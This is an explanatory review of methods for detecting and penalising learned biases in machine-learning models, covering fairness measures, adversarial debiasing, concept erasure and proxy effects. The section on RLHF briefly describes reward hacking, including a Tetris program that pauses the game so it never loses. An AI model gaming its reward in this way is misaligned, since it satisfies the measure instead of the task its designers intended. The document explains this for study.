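# Training models to detect and penalise learned biases: methods and their effectiveness

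## What a learned bias is and how training can penalise it

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a set of examples well. The model picks up any regularity that improves the fit. A *learned bias* is an association that a model acquired in training, that affects its outputs, and that its designers do not want it to use. One way to reduce such a bias is to measure it during training and add the measurement to the quantity that training minimises. A model that uses the association then scores worse than an equally accurate one that does not.

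Some learned biases are stereotypes. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. Half the résumés had women's names and half had men's, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so the age gap did not reflect the actual workforce. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age raised men's scores more than women's.

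Other learned biases don't involve people. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier trained on this set reached 97.3% accuracy on new images with the same mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The background predicted the label often enough that the network had learned to rely on it.

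### Shortcuts, proxies and protected attributes

The background in Waterbirds is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but was reduced to guessing when the shapes moved. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was what mattered, and a test set drawn from the same source would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a pneumonia detector did well only on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance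 from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

Larger and more varied training data did not make the problem go away. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 real questions about images in which a misleading feature points to a wrong answer, such as ski poles in the hands of someone who is walking. They tried 15 models of 2023 to 2025 that answer questions about pictures. None got more than 37.9% right, where random guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks the models scored between 64% and 85%. (GPT-4o's very low 15.3% is partly built in, since the researchers drew the questions from GPT-4o's own errors.)

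A *protected attribute* is a trait such as race or sex on which decisions should not depend. Deleting it from the data usually fails to remove the bias because of *proxies*, features that can stand in for the attribute because they are correlated with it. Amazon once built a tool to pick strong candidates from résumés, and it favoured men. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, removing the applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from details such as the names of all-women colleges. Wording can also reveal gender, and *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reviews evidence that employers can infer it from anonymised résumés. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this problem redundant encoding, and because of it rejects "fairness through unawareness", the approach of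 leaving out the protected attribute.

Shortcuts and protected attributes overlap, but the reasons for not using them differ. Relying on a shortcut is a mistake about the task, which better test data will reveal. A protected attribute may predict the recorded outcome well, both in training and afterwards, and the designers may still rule it out. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats "bias" as a normative term and criticises many papers for never stating which harm they aim to prevent. Lower accuracy is therefore not always a loss. If the labels are past hiring decisions that were prejudiced, for example, a model without that prejudice will agree with them less often.

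### Detecting the bias

Every method of this kind has a detector that signals during training when the bias is influencing the model, and a penalty that uses that signal to change the weights. Detectors come in four kinds.

The simplest way to identify a bias for training is to give each example a group label, such as the applicant's sex or the background behind the bird. Sagawa and colleagues used these labels in group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. The finished model does not need the labels. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020) makes the same point about protected attributes and counts it as a practical advantage, since they are often hard to obtain. However, someone still has to know in advance which bias to look for and then label the data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via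 Influence Functions* (2025) reports results that give an idea of how much the labels help. It includes figures for group DRO and for JTT, a method that uses group labels only on the held-out data for tuning. On the worst group in Waterbirds, group DRO reaches 91.4% and JTT 86.7%. The figures are 88.9% and 81.1% on a set of celebrity faces, but almost equal on a set of online comments, at 70.0% and 69.3%.

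A second model can also detect the bias. *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes adversarial training, in which an auxiliary model learns to predict the protected attribute from the main model's internal representations, and the main model is trained to make those predictions fail. Alternatively, the second model can be deliberately weak, so that it learns little besides the shortcut and its confident answers identify the examples where the shortcut is available.

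Testing for bias with matched pairs requires no group labels. The researcher changes one detail of an input that should not matter and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. Any difference is evidence that the model relies on that detail. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, ran such a test on several open language models. Using 332,044 real job advertisements, they asked the models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

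Last, a human or machine judge can look at outputs and decide whether the bias shaped them. This works for biases that nobody has listed beforehand, but the judge makes errors of its own. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 11,225 of its own wrong answers and asked which came from a misleading feature. It flagged 1,717, but human reviewers accepted only 194 of those, so a penalty based on GPT-4o's judgement alone would have applied mostly to cases the reviewers rejected. Yang and colleagues then tested the accepted cases by generating matched images with and without the suspect feature. In 124 of them, the accuracy of at least one model differed by at least 30 points between the two sets of images.

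### The penalised objective

Ordinary training minimises a task loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Penalised training minimises a sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × bias measure

The *penalty strength* λ (lambda), a number of zero or more, sets how much the bias measure counts relative to the task loss. Suppose two models decide on loan applications. Model A has a task loss of 0.30 and approves one group 20 percentage points more often than the other, a gap of 0.20. Model B has a loss of 0.33 and a gap of 0.05.

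| λ | Model A: 0.30 + 0.20λ | Model B: 0.33 + 0.05λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| 0.1 | 0.320 | 0.335 |
| 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.355 |

B's task loss is 0.03 higher than A's and its gap is 0.15 smaller, so their totals are equal at λ = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2. Minimising the total selects A when λ is below 0.2 and B when it is above.

The value 0.2 applies only to this set-up. If the designers penalise the square of the gap, as one of the penalties in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) does, the same two models swap rank at λ = 0.8. *Counterfactual fairness* weights the two terms as (1 − λ) and λ, which moves the swap from 0.2 to one sixth. Two papers that both report "λ = 0.5" may therefore have penalised bias with very different strength.

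Researchers often set the largest gap they will tolerate, then look for the weakest penalty that keeps the gap within that limit. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* retrains the model for each λ on a list and keeps the smallest λ that meets the fairness constraint. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses a similar search. In the loan example, with a tolerance of 0.10, any λ slightly above 0.2 would be enough.

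Setting λ much higher is risky, because the easiest way to get a small gap may be a useless model. A model C that gives every applicant a 50% chance of repaying has a gap of zero and a task loss of about 0.69 on the usual logarithmic scale. Once λ passes roughly 7, C has a lower total loss than B.

A moderate penalty also changes who gets approved. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) shows this for a rule that must treat all members of a group alike, again with weights of (1 − λ) and λ. Suppose a lender's rule already approves group 2. With no penalty, approving group 1 as well lowers the total only if at least half of its members would repay. At λ = 0.2, a quarter is enough. From λ = 1/3 upwards, approving both groups gives a lower total than approving only group 2, whatever group 1's repayment rate. Refusing everybody also closes the gap,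 and it gives a lower total than approving both groups whenever their repayment rates add up to less than one. Closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain for the other group, is called *levelling down*.

Training makes many small adjustments to the weights, so the bias measure has to change smoothly in response. Because yes-or-no decisions change abruptly, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) computes its penalties from predicted probabilities, one small batch of examples at a time. A small batch may contain very few examples from a small group. A batch of 128 Waterbirds images, for example, contains on average one or two waterbirds on land, so the estimate of how the model treats them is very noisy.

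A bias penalty can fail when a model is large enough to memorise its training set. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) penalises the sum of the gaps between each group's loss and the overall loss. If the model fits every training example perfectly, all those losses are near zero, and so is the penalty, even if the model does badly on one group in new data. A bias measure of zero during training is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless somebody also checks it on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem with group DRO. On the celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and gender was the misleading feature, ordinary training and group DRO both ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO reached 86.7% only when they also limited the size of the weights to prevent memorisation, and its average accuracy was then about one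 point lower than under ordinary training.

### Four measures of bias

*Demographic parity* requires that a favourable decision be equally likely in each group. The approval gap in the loan example measures how far decisions depart from this. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and others, raise two objections. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, it can rule out perfectly accurate decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in the other. A lender who predicted exactly who would repay would approve 60 and 30, a gap of 0.30. Approving 45 from each group instead would mean turning away 15 people who would repay and lending to 15 who would not.

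Hardt and colleagues instead proposed *equalized odds*, which requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same rate among people who would not. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would meet this requirement. The measure relies on the recorded outcomes being right, which is a large assumption if they came from biased decisions.

*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. It is useful for detecting reliance on shortcuts, because the worst group is usually the one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The result depends on how the researcher defines the groups and what they contain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group, such as its mix of bird species, and one method's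 score, which was excellent on the original data, dropped by about 35%.

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which an answer changes when only an irrelevant detail changes. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied it to six language models that labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, comparing each tweet in African American English with a version in Standard American English. The label flipped for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. Translation may have caused some of these flips by altering the meaning, so the researchers translated each tweet back into African American English. They kept only the pairs where the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. The range fell only to 13% to 48%, so dialect explains most of the flips. But the two worst models also relabelled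 at least roughly 19% of the tweets when the wording changed and the dialect didn't. A flip rate needs this kind of baseline because an erratic model may change its answer after any change in the input. The flip rate also doesn't show which group the changes favour. If half the flips favour women and half favour men, the rate can be high while the average gap is zero.

### Where a penalty can enter the training of a language model

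A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it is the stage at which most researchers can afford to intervene. Developers may update all the weights or only a small set of added ones, as in LoRA. The penalty can be an explicit term in the loss, or it can come from training examples on which the shortcut gives wrong answers. Yang and colleagues used such examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that had scored 35.2% on the held-out misleading questions. Its score rose to 45.6% after fine-tuning on the real questions, and to 78.4% after fine-tuning on synthetic images built around the misleading features. The test questions used features it had not trained on, so it had learned something more general than how to handle particular features. Overall performance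 fell by 14%, which suggests that the model had also been using shortcuts to get some of its ordinary answers.

A *reward model* is trained on human preferences, and its scores are used to train a chatbot. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. Like any other classifier, it picks up shortcuts. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, length alone will raise the score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites work by Mire and colleagues (2025) that found a preference for standard English in reward models.

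*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses those scores. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the score minus a penalty, of adjustable strength, for how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point. Developers can subtract a bias penalty in the same way, or they can correct the reward model before using it. Correcting the reward model matters because training reinforces whatever scores well, so a slight preference for length in the reward model can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Geirhos and colleagues class such *reward hacking* as shortcut learning, and give the example of a program that was meant to play Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

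### Prompts and edits at run time

Two other remedies don't change the model's weights. One is to prompt the model to ignore the misleading feature. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, and its accuracy on the 124 questions rose from 16% to 42%, about the level of guessing. Such an instruction is easy to add but must be included in every prompt.

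The other remedy edits the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *CogBias* (2026) describes the basic method, which averages the difference between activations on biased and unbiased cases to get a direction v, then subtracts a multiple of v as the model runs. The multiplier acts much like λ, but the model learns nothing from the edit, and the original behaviour returns as soon as the edit stops.

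These methods are serious alternatives to training. On the dialect problem, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that activation edits raised the share of dialect-matched choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, against 6 to 12 for LoRA fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used dialect-matched text and no explicit bias penalty, so the comparison does not show how well a penalty would have worked. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tries to stop models from judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, has more mixed results. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning scored higher than activation edits in English (98.6 against 95.0) and in languages with little training data (70.1 against 65.3), but slightly lower in other well-resourced languages. The edits also made the models worse at factual questions,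 because they suppress content needed to answer them.

### What to ask of a penalty

The same four questions apply whether the bias involves gender in a hiring model, race in the delivery of housing ads, a word that correlates with the answer in a reasoning test, or a misleading hint in a chatbot's prompt.

A test of whether training reduced the targeted bias should use new data and preferably a measure other than the one in the loss, because training can lower the penalised measure without reducing the bias itself. The size of the reduction also matters. *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* notes that existing methods typically reduce a bias without eliminating it.

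When a penalty harms task performance, average accuracy alone can hide a loss that falls on one group. It also misses some cases of *overcorrection*, where a penalty is so strong or badly aimed that it reverses the bias or removes useful information.

A model that can no longer use one feature may start relying on the next most convenient one, which is called *bias substitution*. The penalised measure will not show this unless the new feature also affects it, so evaluators have to test separately for reliance on other features.

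Training can hide a bias without removing it. A model may give equal approval rates while its internal representations still encode sex or race, and later fine-tuning, or another system that uses those representations, can let that information affect decisions again. Information that survives training meant to remove it is called *leakage*. The usual test is to freeze the trained model and train a new classifier to predict the attribute from the model's representations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, though the model may not use it. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a stronger classifier might have found it.

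## An adversary that tries to recover race or gender from the model

Adversarial debiasing trains the main model to defeat a second network, the *adversary*, which tries to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the main model's output. If no adversary can predict sex from the output better than chance, the output is independent of sex. But training uses only one or a few adversaries, and much of the later research concerns information about the protected attribute that they fail to detect.

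*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) generalised the method so that the adversary's inputs determine the fairness measure. An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces demographic parity. One that also receives the true label enforces equalized odds, because it can already use whatever the label reveals about sex, and the main model only has to remove what its prediction adds to that.

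### The update rule

At each step, training computes two gradients for the main model's weights. The task gradient, ∇L_P, is the direction in which the task loss rises fastest, and ∇L_A is the same for the adversary's loss. The weights then take a small step in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Meanwhile, the adversary updates its own weights to lower L_A. The first term improves the main model's performance on its task. The middle term, the projection, removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. It deals with steps that would help both networks at once, which are common when sex helps to predict the label. The last term makes the adversary worse, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

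Suppose the model has two weights, the task gradient is (3, 4), the adversary's gradient is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the expression equals (2, 4). Stepping against it lowers the first weight, which lowers the adversary's loss despite the penalty. With the projection, the expression is (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). The step now raises the first weight, which raises the adversary's loss, and the task loss still falls because the second weight decreases.

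In a small simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a protected attribute r and a measurement u that was partly a proxy for r. Ordinary training put a weight of about 0.7 on each. Training with the adversary changed the weights to 0.6 on u and −0.6 on r, so the model used r to subtract r's influence from u. The model could not have made this correction if r had been deleted from its inputs.

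The paper also proves that if both networks converge, seeing the prediction doesn't help the adversary. The proof relies on assumptions about the shape of the adversary's loss, which the researchers acknowledge most neural networks don't satisfy.

### Predicting income

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by predicting from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The adversary received the true income bracket as well as the prediction, so the training aimed for equalized odds.

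| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn more than $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant. The model missed only two fewer high-earning women than before but 222 more high-earning men, so this gap closed almost entirely by levelling down, with the model getting worse at recognising men. It also wrongly placed 193 more women and 164 fewer men in the high-income bracket, which closed the gap in that error.

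Accuracy fell more for women than for men, which the overall figure does not show. The paper's counts imply a drop of 3.5 percentage points for women, from 92.9% to 89.4%, and only 0.5 points for men. If a high prediction brings a benefit such as credit, some women gain from the extra errors, but the predictions about women are less reliable than before.

Early training attempts also got stuck in poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Raising α steadily while shrinking the step size helped, though Zhang and colleagues still call the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

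### A fresh classifier recovers the attribute

The adversary in the income experiment received only the model's final prediction. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) attached theirs to the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers the network computes from a text before making a prediction. They used *gradient reversal*, a technique introduced by Ganin and Lempitsky, which places a layer between the representation and the adversary. The layer passes the numbers through unchanged but multiplies the training signal coming back from the adversary by −λ. The adversary trains on the ordinary signal and gets better at predicting the demographic attribute, while the reversed signal trains the main model to make that prediction harder.

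The main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji. The protected attribute was the author's race, which was inferred from location and wording, so in effect it was a label for dialect, African American or Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that race and sentiment were unrelated and random guesses about race would be right half the time. Even so, a classifier trained on an ordinary sentiment model's representations recovered race with 64.5% accuracy.

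With adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to around chance and stayed there, standing at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the model and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. In three other pairings of task and attribute, covering race, gender and age, attackers scored between 57.3% and 63.1%, again with the adversary near 50%. Adversarial training had removed some of the information and lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points, but the adversary's accuracy did not show how much information remained.

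One classifier's failure to recover race or gender is only weak evidence that the information is gone, and adversarial training probably makes that evidence weaker. The main model is trained only against the adversary's current state, so when the adversary learns to detect one pattern, the model can shift the information to another. The adversary can therefore score at chance indefinitely while the information remains. An attacker works on a representation that has stopped changing, and so may recover what the adversary missed.

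Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the model had removed all demographic clues from its training examples and merely failed to generalise. Attackers tested on held-out parts of the training data still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. The tweets that attackers classified most consistently tended to contain rarer words, perhaps because those words appeared too few times in training for the adversary to remove the clues.

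An adversary can even introduce a bias. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) applied adversarial removal to a classifier that did not use the unwanted feature, and the classifier began to use it.

### More adversaries, fewer labels

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce the leakage by strengthening the adversary, using larger networks, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once. For race and sentiment, five adversaries cut the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but two raised it to 57.4%. The model could no longer learn its main task with ten adversaries or with λ set to 5. No configuration worked best in every case, and none removed all the leakage.

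Using several adversaries adds little if they all learn the same clues. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) added a penalty for overlap between the adversaries' internal representations, which pushes them towards being orthogonal (at right angles). They trained on tweets in which dialect predicted sentiment 80% of the time and tested on balanced data. Without debiasing, the true positive rate, the share of positive tweets that the model recognises, differed between dialects by 31.8 points. One adversary reduced this gap to 13.0, an ordinary ensemble to 12.0 and the diverse ensemble to 8.4. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%, as expected when a model stops relying on a feature that is misleading on the test data.

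Training with the diverse ensemble barely reduced leakage from the hidden layer. A linear classifier recovered dialect from that layer with 85.6% accuracy before debiasing and 84.5% after. Accuracy in recovering dialect from the model's output fell more, from 70.1% to 61.1%, so the final decision evidently depended less on dialect even though the hidden layer still encoded it. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to their set-up, which kept a large pretrained text encoder fixed and trained only the layers above it. Anyone who uses only this classifier benefits from its fairer decisions, but a team that reuses its hidden representations gets almost no protection.

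Adversarial training also requires labels for the protected attribute, which many datasets lack. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, showed that the adversary and the main model can learn from different examples. On the sentiment task, labels for 10% of the tweets worked about as well as labels for all of them. With 1%, debiasing still worked but reduced accuracy more. On a hate-speech dataset with about 31,000 training tweets, age labels for 0.1% (roughly 31 tweets) worked nearly as well as labels for all of them. Using race labels from another dataset was less effective than labelling 1% of the target data, though some models still halved the gap with little loss of accuracy.

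*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) uses no protected labels. It attaches a small detector to every layer of the main model. Each detector receives that layer's representation, but not the correct answer, and learns to predict whether the main model will get the example right. Yin and colleagues reason that if a detector can do this without information about the task, the example probably contains a simple feature that the model is using as a shortcut. The method flags such examples, along with those the model gets wrong. A separate adversary at each layer then learns to tell flagged examples from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the main model to make the two groups indistinguishable.

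With the language model BERT, MABR cut the true positive gap between dialects from 24.3 points to 13.7 on a sentiment task, while accuracy slipped from 77.1% to 76.6%. In predicting people's occupations from their biographies, it reduced the average gap between men and women from 13.5 points to 10.1, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Using detectors and adversaries at only one layer gave a gap of 12.8, so most of that reduction came from the extra layers. These results cover only the model's predictions, because Yin and colleagues didn't test whether a newly trained attacker could recover race or gender, the test that had revealed the earlier adversaries' shortcomings. They also assume that easily predicted examples are biased, which may be wrong because some examples are easy for good reasons.

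### Removing a direction

Researchers can also edit a model's representations after training, instead of training the model against an adversary. Early work did this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and give similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its component along a "gender direction", roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They set that component to zero for words that should be neutral, which removed the bias by this definition.

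Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender bias in word vectors remained after they were edited to remove it. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words then predicted the gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé classifier could learn a bias from some of these words and generalise it to the others.

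A second set of embeddings, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch to confine gender to one removable coordinate, did worse on the classifier test, with the classifier reaching 96.5% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had also used an adversary to debias word analogies, and their method relied on the same gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for that method but did not test it.

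Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let the data determine which directions to remove. Their method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Such a classifier scores a representation x by a weighted sum w·x. INLP then replaces every x by

x − (w·x / w·w) w

which has no component along w, so the classifier gives everyone the same score. A new classifier may still find the attribute in another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

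After 35 rounds of removing learned directions from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten based on hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father" lowered it only to 80.7%. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds.

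INLP lowers accuracy more when the attribute and the task are closely linked. With BERT representations of biographies, it roughly halved the gap in true positive rates between men and women, from 0.184 to 0.095, and lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 80.9% to 75.2%. On tweets where race and sentiment were strongly correlated, it cut the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Han and colleagues found that removing more of the information did not make decisions fairer. On their own skewed tweets, INLP reduced linear leakage from the hidden layer to 66.6%, far below what adversaries achieved, but left a true positive gap of 25.1 points.

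### What a linear guarantee covers

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, along the difference between the two groups' average representations, gives similar linear protection to 35 rounds of INLP and disturbs the remaining information less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why with a proof that, for any convex loss, including the logarithmic loss most classifiers use, a linear predictor's average loss on a group is never lower than its loss at the group's average point. So if all groups have the same average point, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that gives everybody the same answer. Conversely, if no linear predictor can improve on a constant answer under any such loss, the averages must be equal.

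LEACE uses a formula, with no training, to make the groups' average representations equal while changing each one as little as possible. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, removes the direction in which the group averages differ, and then undoes the rescaling.

A small example shows the limits of the guarantee. Suppose a single number represents each person. Half of group A are at −2 and half at 2, while half of group B are at −1 and half at 1. Both groups average zero, so if they are equally large, a logistic regression gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to A. A classifier that uses the distance from zero identifies everyone correctly. Even a single cut-off that assigns everyone above 1.5 to A and everyone else to B is right 75% of the time, because the theorem concerns the loss that training minimises and does not limit the accuracy of every cut-off.

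The theorem also applies only to the data used to compute the averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on face images with four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret. It measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 every time, as the proof requires, so this test would have missed the leakage found on new data. There, linear attackers reached 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks 0.863 to 0.903.

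When the attribute and the task are correlated, equalising the groups' average scores can reveal the attribute among people with the same outcome. In the earlier loan example, 60% of one group would repay and 30% of the other, so a perfect score of 1 for those who repay and 0 for the rest averages 0.6 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from everyone in the first group makes the averages equal, but those who repay then score 0.7 in the first group and 1 in the second, so their scores reveal their group exactly. More generally, He and colleagues prove that if task and attribute are correlated, a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task cannot have equal group averages both overall and within each task class.

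This effect appeared in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. It also made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones, a clear overcorrection. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

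He and colleagues then changed LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis, while allowing the overall difference that the diagnosis explains. The linear classifier's score recovered to 0.865, and leakage was almost unchanged at 0.767. On the face images, the change helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated. Ravfogel and colleagues had used a similar refinement in 2020, training each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

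Other recent work also aims to defeat nonlinear attackers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes adversarial erasure as often incomplete and unstable, and instead trains an encoder and decoder to keep everything except the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much usefulness is lost at each stage. They find that less is lost with representations from more capable models, which separate different kinds of information better. But the argument of He and colleagues also applies to these methods. If the task and the attribute are correlated, a representation that is useful for the task and fully independent of the attribute must still reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the correct label.

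## A hiring model that closed a gender gap by scoring hair length

Designers can penalise unequal decisions directly instead of removing gender from a model's internal representations. Training uses each applicant's gender to measure the gap between men's and women's hiring rates, but the finished model never receives gender as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) tested such a method on simulated hiring records. The model nearly equalised the two rates by giving extra credit for long hair.

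Designers want this combination because US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* covers decisions based on a protected attribute, including the deliberate use of a proxy for it. *Disparate impact* covers practices that look neutral but unjustifiably harm one group. Leaving gender out of the inputs seems to avoid disparate treatment, and equal hiring rates seem to avoid disparate impact.

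### A limit on covariance

The method came from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. They aimed to satisfy the 80% rule, a guideline supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Because selection rates change too abruptly to train on, Zafar and colleagues limited a smoother quantity, the covariance between the protected attribute z and the score d(x), which is positive for applicants the model would hire:

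−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

Here N is the number of training examples and z̄ is the average of z. Training minimises the task loss within this limit, which has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. A smaller c corresponds to a larger λ.

If z is 1 for women and 0 for men, with equal numbers of each, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between women's and men's average scores. Setting c to zero therefore forces the averages to be equal. Equal averages don't guarantee equal hiring rates, but in the tests by Zafar and colleagues, rates were more equal when the covariance was lower.

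In the simulation, past hiring depended only on experience. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, and an applicant with about 10 years had an even chance of being hired. Women also had longer hair. Suppose the difference averaged 10 centimetres, and a model scores applicants by their years of experience plus b times their hair length in centimetres. With b at zero, men's average score is 6 points higher. Setting b to 0.6 closes this gap, because 10 × 0.6 = 6, and makes each centimetre of hair count as much as about seven months of experience. The model could also close the gap by ignoring experience, but then it could hardly predict who was hired, whereas adding hair length keeps much of the information in experience.

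Lipton and colleagues trained the model on 70% of 2,000 simulated applicants and tested it on the rest, where it hired women at 105% of the rate for men. Several women with at least 12 years' experience lost their places because their hair was short, and several men with too little experience gained places because theirs was long.

### Why the penalty favours proxies

The objective rewards the same behaviour in more flexible models. When the model hires one more applicant, the effect on accuracy depends on p, the probability that the applicant is suitable. The effect on the gap depends on the applicant's gender. Gender is not among the inputs, so the best available substitute is w, the probability that someone with the applicant's features is a woman. Among applicants with the same p, hiring those with the highest w closes the gap fastest, with no extra loss of accuracy.

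Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best possible rule of this kind. If there are equally many men and women, and both kinds of error are equally costly, the rule is to hire whenever

p − 0.5 + λ(w − 0.5) > 0

A feature that carries no information about suitability can therefore still change the decision through w. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this person-by-person adjustment to several protected attributes.

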